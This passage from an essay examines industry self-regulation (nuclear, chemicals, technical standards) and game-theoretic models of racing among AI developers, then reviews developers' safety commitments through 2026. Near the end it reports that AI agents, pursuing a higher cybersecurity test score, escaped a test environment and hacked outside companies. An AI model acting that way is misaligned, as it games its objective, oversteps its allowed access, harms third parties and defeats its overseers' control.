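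Firms can repair their industry's reputation without fixing the underlying problem, whereas fishers cannot restore a stock by persuading people that there are plenty of fish. King and Lenox noted in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) that a trade association can try to change what the public believes without changing its members' conduct.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

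In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated called for strict regulation but also told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Until then, Joseph Rees writes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), each utility had behaved like an "island unto itself". The institute's first chairman said that each licensee had now become "a hostage of each other licensee".

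After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a possible model for oil companies. Twenty-six utilities then ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and the institute inspected every site once every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 people. About a third were permanent staff, a third were on long loan from utilities, and the rest came from other companies' plants for a single inspection. The team spent two weeks at the plant, watched its operators handle simulated emergencies, and graded the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

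Once a year the institute's president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and showed them every plant's grade. An executive whose plant was graded 4 had to explain himself on the spot. At dinner afterwards, before a larger audience, the institute congratulated only the plants graded 1. One chief executive said that this got "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer". The other executives might also lend the poor performer staff to help fix its problems.

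The grades also affected insurance costs. Utilities insured their plants against damage through a company they jointly owned, which could see the grades and charged less for well-rated plants. The insurer also required each utility to stay active in the institute or show that it had equivalent oversight, and no utility ever left the institute. These insurance terms were a selective incentive of the kind Olson described. If a utility ignored the institute's advice, the institute could take the matter to the utility's chief executive, then to its board, and finally suspend its membership. INPO's own *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) says the institute had never needed to suspend a member.

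The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backed all this up with its power to close a plant. From 1984 the institute's inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping on the job. The owner's response did not satisfy them, and their concerns prompted the regulator to order a shutdown. When the owner submitted a plan for reopening, an industry panel condemned it, and several top executives lost their jobs. Other utilities learned that the institute could seriously damage a company that defied it, though it had needed the regulator's power.

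Plants improved a great deal. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced over 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates had fallen to about a seventh of their earlier levels. It is hard to say how much of this the institute achieved, because every utility with a reactor belonged to it and there were no outsiders to compare them with. Utilities also had their own reasons to improve, since a plant that runs more of the time earns more. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, also credits the regulator and the utilities' own safety culture.

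The system also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten deep into the lid of the reactor vessel, and the institute blamed the plant's weak safety culture. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has argued that some inspections lacked rigour and that the institute cannot be impartial while the industry pays for it. Outsiders have trouble judging this because the institute keeps its grades secret, whereas Valencia's water court questions farmers publicly in the street.

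In the institute's early years, utilities could share safety improvements without losing business because they hardly competed for customers. Most had a regional monopoly and charged state-regulated prices. By 2007 utilities competed in some areas, but the institute reported that they were still sharing safety information, under a rule against using it for commercial advantage.

### Chemicals after Bhopal

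In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association required its members to adopt Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada.

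Its six codes listed more than 100 management practices but did not say how much a firm had to achieve. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction of wastes", which a firm could in principle satisfy by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress each year and sent the results to the association, and nobody else had to check them. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By 2000 the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

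King and Lenox tested the programme on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms, using the emissions that factories had to report to the government from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each factory's emissions with those expected from a factory of the same size in the same line of business. By this measure, a firm improved if its factories became cleaner relative to similar ones.

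Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison relies on firms that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, and most did neither. King and Lenox therefore hesitated to say that the programme had made members worse, and were more confident that it had not made them better. The industry's toxic emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Non-members began cutting theirs faster after 1990, while members kept to about their earlier pace.

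King and Lenox blamed opportunism. A firm could display the badge, assess itself and skip the expensive work, and the badge would make it harder for outsiders to tell that firm from one that had made an effort. Firms with the worst records gain the most from the badge, so they have the strongest reason to join, a problem economists call adverse selection. Firms outside the association were free riding too. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, noted that firms can enjoy many of a trade association's collective benefits without joining.

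The evidence for adverse selection is fairly weak. Members in 1990 were dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business, but the association had imposed the code on companies that already belonged to it, so few can have joined to disguise a poor record. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms joined in large numbers later or that clean ones left. Members also tended to be larger and better known, which fits Olson's account of big members that have enough at stake to act even when others free ride.

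Yet the programme seemed to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after Bhopal, but less once Responsible Care had begun. The industry may have partly deserved this protection. Economists later tried to correct for firms' choice to join, using data from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants but had between 0.7 and 3 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants. Firms may have focused on preventing accidents because an explosion wrecks their own property and makes the news.

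Andrew King argued in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes have a clear and impartial check on whether members comply. The chemical association moved towards such a check. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), it responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying it had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a security programme with outside verification. From 2005 it required outside certification of the whole programme.

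Third-party certification made little measurable difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents. One likely reason is that auditors certifying a management system check whether a firm has procedures for reducing pollution, and a heavily polluting plant can have those. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports outside audits at nearly 1,200 facilities and a 6% fall in hazardous air pollutants since 2017. Those figures cover only members, so they cannot show whether members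 did better than other firms.

### Rivals who share a technical standard

A technical standard is a common design, such as the USB plug, that lets different companies' products work together. Rival firms write many of these standards in committees. Using a standard doesn't wear it out, and each new user usually makes it more valuable to the others. In *Governing the Anti-commons* (2013), the economist Timothy Simcoe therefore saw underuse, rather than overuse, as the main danger. If many companies own patents on parts of a standard, each can charge for access or refuse it, and too few people will use the standard, a problem known as an "anti-commons".

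Suppose four companies each hold a patent that every device needs, and manufacturers will make 100 million devices, minus one million for every cent of total royalty per device. If each company sets its most profitable royalty given what the others charge, each charges 20 cents. Manufacturers then make 20 million devices, and each company earns 4 million dollars. If the four agreed on 12.5 cents each, manufacturers would make 50 million devices and each company would earn 6.25 million dollars. But a company that expected the others to keep to the agreement could charge 31.25 cents and earn about 9.8 million dollars, so the agreement needs enforcement.

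Some standards bodies settle patent licensing terms in advance. Companies that make certified Bluetooth products, for example, must license their essential patents to one another free of charge. Most bodies ask only for a promise to license on "reasonable and non-discriminatory" terms, and companies dispute what that means. Simcoe and two colleagues found that patents declared relevant to a standard were five to seven times as likely to end up in court as similar patents. Challenging a royalty raises the second-order dilemma again, because the manufacturer pays for the lawsuit itself while its competitors may get the lower rate too.

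Simcoe found close parallels in standards bodies for several of Ostrom's eight principles. Members can usually help change the rules, and small working groups sit inside larger national and international bodies. Companies monitor one another at "plug fests", where they test whether their products work together. Graduated sanctions were hard to find. Excluding a manufacturer makes the standard less useful to everyone, whereas excluding a fisher leaves more fish for the rest. A standards body can withhold its logo or design around a patent whose owner will not cooperate, but the second threat is much weaker once companies have built products around the standard. Cox and colleagues had tested whether villages that follow more of the principles do better, but Simcoe did not run a similar test on standards bodies.

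Companies can leave the work of writing standards to others. Of 245 companies that made products for one Ethernet standard, only 71 sent anyone to the committee's meetings. Large firms do much of the work because they gain most from a bigger market, and IBM reportedly spent $500 million on standards in 2005. Firms also take part hoping to get their own technology adopted, which draws in contributors but gives them more to fight over. Simcoe's earlier *Standard Setting Committees* (2010) linked slower output at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many internet standards, to conflicts over who would benefit as the internet became commercial.

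### Enforcement among competitors

| | Nuclear institute | Responsible Care before 2005 | Standards bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group size** | 26 utilities in 2010, all that ran reactors | About 160 of some 1,500 chemical firms in 1996 | From a few founders to anyone who wants to take part |
| **Monitoring** | Long inspections, partly by staff from other utilities | Members assessed themselves | Compatibility tests; users watch patent terms |
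| **Sanctions** | Poor grades in front of peers, dearer insurance | Peer pressure; expulsion possible | Loss of a logo; lawsuits |
| **Outside threat** | A regulator that could close a plant | Public distrust and the risk of new laws | Competition authorities and rival standards |
| **Rivalry** | Little at first | Strong | Strong, including over whose technology to use |

These cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered most. The chemical industry offers one useful comparison, because outside certification improved the monitoring and left most other conditions unchanged. The results were still poor, which suggests that checks achieve little if they cover the wrong things or if failing them has few consequences for the firm.

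Evidence from offshore oil suggests that the regulator matters a great deal. From 2004 to 2009, offshore workers in American waters died at more than four times the European rate per hour worked, although many of the same companies operated in both. The Deepwater Horizon commission blamed differences in safety culture and regulation. The American regulator had relied heavily on standards from the American Petroleum Institute. That institute was also the industry's main lobbyist, whereas the nuclear institute does not lobby for nuclear power. According to one industry representative, the petroleum institute's standards had become the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost any company could reach.

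Competition also creates a legal obstacle, because a group of firms that penalises one of its members can look like a cartel. The Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* noted that this worries oil companies more than regulated utilities. The fear has some basis, since a firm can use a common rule against a competitor. In 1982 the US Supreme Court held an engineering society liable under competition law after the chairman of one of its committees acted in his employer's interest.

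King and Lenox suggested leaving penalties to "informed outsiders", such as a regulator or an independent certifier, who have no competitor to harm. These outsiders need information that companies may prefer not to disclose. King and Lenox could compare members of Responsible Care with other firms only because American law makes factories report their toxic emissions, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries.

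## Formal models of competition between AI developers

Several heads of AI companies fear a disaster, such as people losing control of a very capable system, that would ruin their own company even if a competitor caused it. A lower risk of that disaster is a collective good for all developers. Each developer can contribute to it in at least four ways, which differ in how easily other developers can free ride.

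| Contribution | How contributions combine | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety research | Mostly best shot, since one method that works serves everyone | Each may wait for another to find it |
| A slower pace | Sum if every developer adds its own risk, weakest link if the fastest one sets the risk for all | Customers may leave whoever slows down |
| Readiness for emergencies | Sum for money and staff, weakest link for passing on an alarm | Most of the benefit goes to outsiders |
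| Public trust | Close to weakest link, since one accident can undo the others' care | A careless firm uses up trust that others built |

There are few frontier developers, so in Olson's terms they form an intermediate group, or a privileged one if one of them has enough at stake to act alone. This assumes developers can see what the others are doing. The public, which would also suffer in a disaster, is a latent group.

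In Olson's terms, safety is an inclusive good, because one developer's added care doesn't reduce the safety available to the others. Customers are an exclusive good, since money spent on one company's model is mostly not spent on another's. A developer that slows down for the sake of safety therefore gives up some customers. Even if a group of developers all want safety, they can be as vulnerable to a single firm that doesn't slow down as Olson's firms are to one that doesn't help keep prices up.

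### Five developers

Suppose five developers would each lose 100 in a disaster. Each can pace, which means slowing its capability work so that safety work can keep up. Each developer that paces cuts the probability of disaster by 0.02 and loses 5 in business. The table compares each outcome with the one in which nobody paces.

| Developers that pace | Net gain to each that paces | Gain to each that does not |
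|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

A developer that paces alone gains 2 but gives up 5. If all five developers pace, each gains 10 and gives up 5, for a net gain of 5. A coalition needs at least three members to benefit them, and three may also be the largest stable coalition. If one of three members leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop, and the one that left gains nothing. If one of five leaves, the other four still benefit from pacing, so the one that left has a net gain of 8 instead of 5. A developer with 300 at stake would pace without any agreement, because its own restraint is worth 6 to it, more than the 5 it gives up.

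Now suppose that the risk falls by 0.10 if all five pace and not at all otherwise. A developer that paces gains 5 if the other four also pace and loses 5 if any of them does not. This is an assurance game. If each of the others paces independently with probability *p*, pacing is worthwhile only if 10*p*⁴ is at least 5, so *p* has to be at least 0.84. The developer with 300 at stake can no longer reduce the risk alone, but it would gain 30 if everyone paced, so it could cover the whole group's costs of 25.

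In both versions the developers count only their own losses. Suppose all five already pace and could take a further measure that cuts the risk of disaster by another 0.10 and costs each of them 15. A disaster would cost them 500 in total, so the measure is worth 50 to them and costs 75, and they would reject it even if they cooperated perfectly. If the disaster would also cost the public 10,000, the measure is worth 1,050 to the developers and the public combined. Cooperation among developers solves the dilemma between them but doesn't make them count the public's losses.

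### Teams, enmity and information

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013 report; 2016 journal article) models a race between *n* teams in which only the winner's precautions matter. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams.

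Suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Trimming safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *es* more to it than losing to a rival. The same cut adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two balance at

*s* = μ/(*en*)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity both lower *s*. A higher μ raises it, because there is less to gain from cutting corners when skill mostly decides the race.

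The next table applies the report's formulas to μ = 2, where the gap between the best and worst possible team is twice what a team gains by dropping every precaution.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's skill | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each knows its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
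| Everyone knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge raises the risk because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to gamble. However, extra teams reduce the risk, rather than raise it, if teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team taking chances. With μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. It can also be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than only their own when skill matters little and enmity is low.

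This result does not imply that developers should keep secrets. In the model, each team chooses once and cannot respond to what a rival does. In repeated play, as an earlier section showed, people keep cooperating mainly because they can see when someone lapses. The model also deals with information about how capable a rival is, not about whether it is keeping its commitments.

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield considered agreements directly, without a formal model, in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They listed five conditions that favour cooperation on safety: developers trust one another to cooperate, gain a lot if all do, lose little if they cooperate and the others don't, gain little by exploiting the others, and lose a lot if nobody cooperates. The five-developer example shows how one condition can make up for weakness in another. If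 a developer gave up 2 by pacing instead of 5, the confidence it needs in each of the others would fall from 84% to 67%. But trust helps only in an assurance game, as the herders' game showed.

### The prize for arriving first

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or outdo people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides a limited budget between speed and safety. With more firms in the race, each spends a larger share on speed, and existential risk rises.

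When the number of competing firms exceeds a certain threshold, the firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources makes the outcome safer below this threshold and more dangerous above it, although AGI arrives sooner in both cases.

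Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to estimate how much faster rivals go than they would under a common rule. Three developers each choose what share of their computing power to devote to making models more capable. The race starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. A developer that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them wipes out all three. Slowing down helps because it gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate.

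In this model, a developer delays another month only if doing so reduces the danger enough. Under a common rule, the required reduction is 0.25% a month, which is just the cost of waiting for profits. For a racing developer, it is about 8.3%. Of this, 0.25 percentage points are again the cost of waiting, 0.5 arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, and 7.5 come from the customers a developer takes from rivals by having a head start.

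| Case | Share of computing on capability | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One slows to the common-rule pace, two race | 35% for the two | – | 57% |
| Two developers race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race, arriving first matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
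| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 75% and the 18 months are inputs from a published scenario, and Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing developers would spend 50%. The table therefore shows how much the results depend on the prize, which nobody has measured, and is not a forecast. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less than half of the difference on average. If safety knowledge did not grow with time, delay would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down.

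Like the united group of five, Gan's common rule maximises the developers' joint payoff but leaves out the public's losses.

The two papers differ on what happens when one developer slows down alone. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors expect rivals to slow down too if the commitment is credible. In Gan's model, a small slowdown by one of three developers makes the others slow down only if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer otherwise has at stake. If the prize is worth less than that, the others speed up.

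Gan also found that the contest would disappear if every developer published its capability findings immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so all would slow to the common-rule pace without being required to. In practice, developers publish late and leave things out. Publishing would also give the findings to foreign rivals, which the model ignores.

### Would each stop if the others did?

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, reduces the problem to two players who can each build a superintelligence or pause. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the size of the loss if the winner's system escapes control, and *P* the probability that it does. If neither builds, both get 0. A player whose rival pauses gets (1 − *P*)*W* − *PD* by building, so it prefers to pause if

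*P* > *W*/(*W* + *D*)

A player prefers to hold back if its rival does, once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold. That threshold is 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if the two are equally large. Above the threshold, the game is an assurance game, because a player whose rival builds still prefers to build. The danger is there anyway, and building gives the player a chance to win.

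Commenters on the essay pointed out that *W* may be very large for someone who hopes that superintelligence will save them from ageing and death. Developers may also disagree about *P*. If *D* is nine times *W*, a developer who puts *P* at 20% would honour a mutual pause, but one who puts it at 2% would break the pause.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), David Tan's model of a two-player race, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. Ruin is the same for both players whoever causes it, so neither player counts it when comparing its options, and both deploy early. The same is true in the essay's game once a player expects its rival to build. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a player can ever have good reason to expect its rival to hold back.

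Two papers by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh examine what those grounds might be. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance until they choose to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by the time a little more capability would add less to profits, in percentage terms, than to the risk of losing them all. If firms learn of a stop slowly enough, racing until disaster is also an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm would gain by changing course alone. It is the only equilibrium if each firm strongly suspects that the other will never stop. Learning sooner does not always help, because at intermediate levels of trust it can tempt each firm to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

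*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and disaster can strike only while the more advanced firm is ahead of safety knowledge. This makes restraint a weakest-link good, since a firm's caution does not protect it if its rival is more advanced. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's progress at full speed lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety knowledge advances at half of full speed.

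Profits grow at a rate of 1 if both firms race and 0.5 if both pace themselves to keep level with safety. Racing together adds 0.5 to growth, so the firms cannot sustain joint pacing permanently if the hazard is below 0.5. A firm that paces while its rival races regardless gives up growth of 1, so racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard exceeds 1. When the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria, as in an assurance game. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which favours pacing.

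Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its newest models for a while can build a lead before its rival reacts. In some cases, pacing survives only if this delay is short. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing an outside evaluator in each company could shorten the delay. Their result is the opposite of the one in *Racing to the Precipice* because their firms can respond to what they observe.

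Developers also have to agree on who waits for whom. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the follower catches up, and a leader may refuse to do so if it thinks it can get better terms. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes this point about developers choosing compatible designs for their systems. Neither developer gains by departing from compatible designs once they have settled on them, but each may first hold out for the designs it prefers, especially if they expect to bargain again at the next release.

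There is a little experimental evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose between safe and unsafe development. In each of at least five rounds, a safe choice moved a player forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reuses the game. Participants who fell behind took more risks. The researchers also predicted a difference between higher and lower levels of danger, but did not find one. Because a failure wiped out only the earnings of the player who had taken the risks, the experiment provides evidence about the pressure to keep up, but little about how people treat a danger they share.

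### Why preparedness is short of money

All these models deal with preventing a disaster. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that developers and governments neglect planning for what they would do if prevention failed. Mengesha calls this readiness a classic public good. Its benefits spread over hospitals, banks, power companies and everyone who depends on them, while the burden falls on whichever organization pays for standby staff or slows its own work.

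Companies have further reasons to hold back. A written plan that says "if this happens, we will shut the model down" limits what managers can do later and weakens their position with regulators and competitors, so they prefer to stay vague. Choosing the trigger is expensive and easy to get wrong. False alarms create pressure to relax the standard, and a trigger that is too lax lets harm build up unnoticed. Warning systems also decay without steady funding, which makes them look like a poor investment and the next budget harder to win.

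Uncertainty about how much restraint is needed may make cooperation harder. Mengesha cites climate experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which groups had to contribute enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. Cooperation collapsed when they did not know where the threshold was. In the assurance version of the five-developer example, everyone knows that all five must pace, but real developers do not know how much restraint is enough, so each can hope that a little less will be sufficient.

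Mengesha's remedy is a public registry where companies and agencies file their "if-then" plans before a crisis, so that each knows what the others intend. This would help most with alarms and joint responses, where the main obstacle is not knowing what others will do. It would do less to get anyone to pay for standby capacity, so Mengesha also proposes rewards, such as access to public computing power, and bonds that a company forfeits if it fails to act. Mengesha argues from incentives and from other industries, but does not measure how much developers spend on readiness or how much would be enough.

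### Does talk of a race create one?

Critics object that these models assume a rivalry that is partly a matter of belief. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *AI race* warns that leaders and intellectuals who describe AI as winner-take-all may make cooperation harder and conflict worse. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that racing is in nobody's self-interest, because seeking international cooperation would serve each side better. A commentator's essay, *The AGI Windfall Mirage*, denies that China is racing to AGI and points to China's targets for spreading AI use, 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets are weak evidence, since a country can pursue both AGI and widespread adoption.

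The objection is strongest in an assurance game. In the example where all five must pace, a developer that is 90% sure that each of the others will pace expects to gain about 1.6 by pacing. If speeches about an unstoppable race reduce its confidence to 80%, it expects to lose about 0.9 by pacing, so it stops and the predicted race happens.

Defenders of the race models can reply that competition for customers exists whatever people call it. In Gan's model, this competition accounts for most of a racing developer's reluctance to wait.

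Statements by the heads of the companies give some support to the critics. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who answered "I think so" when asked in January 2026 whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. A player in an assurance game would answer the same way. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would also prefer that everyone pause, but this preference fits a Prisoner's Dilemma too, since its players would also rather everyone stopped than no one. He added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, a difficulty that would matter less in an assurance game.

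## What AI developers have promised and done, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House that they would develop AI safely. They agreed to test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and to share information about risks with one another and with governments. They also agreed to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists these and several other promises but sets no penalty for breaking them. In Olson's terms the seven companies formed an intermediate group, so his theory does not predict whether they would keep their promises.

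### Scoring the promises

Nine more companies had signed the White House commitments by July 2024, bringing the total to 16. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 on their public disclosures, using a rubric based on the commitments. The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of them scored zero.

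That last result is surprising, because a thief who copies a model's weights hurts the company that paid to train it. Protecting the weights is therefore partly a private good, and companies should need little encouragement to do it. The likely explanation is that companies rarely describe their defences in public and the researchers could give credit only for what they could see, which makes the scores a better guide to openness than to safety.

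In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries made more specific promises. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025, explaining what levels of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below them. If it could not keep a model's risks below those levels, it would not develop or deploy the model.

Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time Lily Stelling and three colleagues assessed them in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). The researchers used 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. They calculated that a company could reach 52% by adopting the best practices already in the other companies' frameworks. Anyone can read and copy these documents, so ignorance of better rules cannot explain most of the shortfall.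 The companies did better at publishing frameworks, which anyone can check, than at making them good, which only an expert can judge.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Some frameworks let a company relax its limits if a competitor does not match them. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It would still keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

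Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar clause in a footnote. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, because it would be adding little to the total risk. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 framework that its measures would protect society only if other developers provided similar protection. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and dropped an earlier promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead.

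These companies resemble the conditional cooperators in the laboratory, but those participants responded to the average contribution, while a single careless rival can trigger the companies' clauses. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance in a given year of relaxing their limits for their own reasons. The chance that at least one does so is 41%, and the clauses would then allow the others to relax theirs. The clauses could also discourage a developer from going first, since its rivals might follow. But this threat is weak because the clauses permit a company to respond without requiring it to.

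In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic would support a pause only if several well-resourced developers in several countries stopped on the same terms. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* explains the company's argument that pausing alone would mostly give the lead to whoever kept going. OpenAI held that month that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted its view that democratic governments must set the rules.

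### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum publishes reports that any developer can use, on subjects such as how to test models for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Only members receive this information, so it is a club good and a selective incentive to join.

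The forum also helped set up a fund for independent safety research, with a little over $10 million to start. Some of the money came from philanthropists, the kind of patrons who have launched many citizens' groups. Anthropic's stock market flotation in November 2026 raised about 8,000 times the fund's starting amount. Developers spend far more on in-house safety research, where they can choose the questions and use the results first. Olson's theory would predict a small fund for research that benefits everybody.

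### The government steps in

An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary arrangement giving the US government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

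The June order coerced only one company. Olson had in mind coercion such as a tax or a union's compulsory dues, which makes everyone contribute under a known rule, so nobody fears paying alone. An order against one company can make others more willing to agree to a government request, but it does not assure them that their rivals will bear the same burden.

In August the government agreed a new voluntary framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies. The government kept the rules private, and smaller developers complained (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). Secrecy also weakens conditional cooperation, because a developer that has not seen the rules cannot easily tell whether a rival is following them.

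### The July statement and OpenAI's pause

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, added that no individual actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

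Yet OpenAI had already begun to slow down alone. On 21 July it disclosed that its AI agents, while trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped a test environment and hacked at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and reward, for two weeks on the models it intended to release. It was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the models being monitored. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a frontier developer had publicly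 slowed a model because of cybersecurity concerns.

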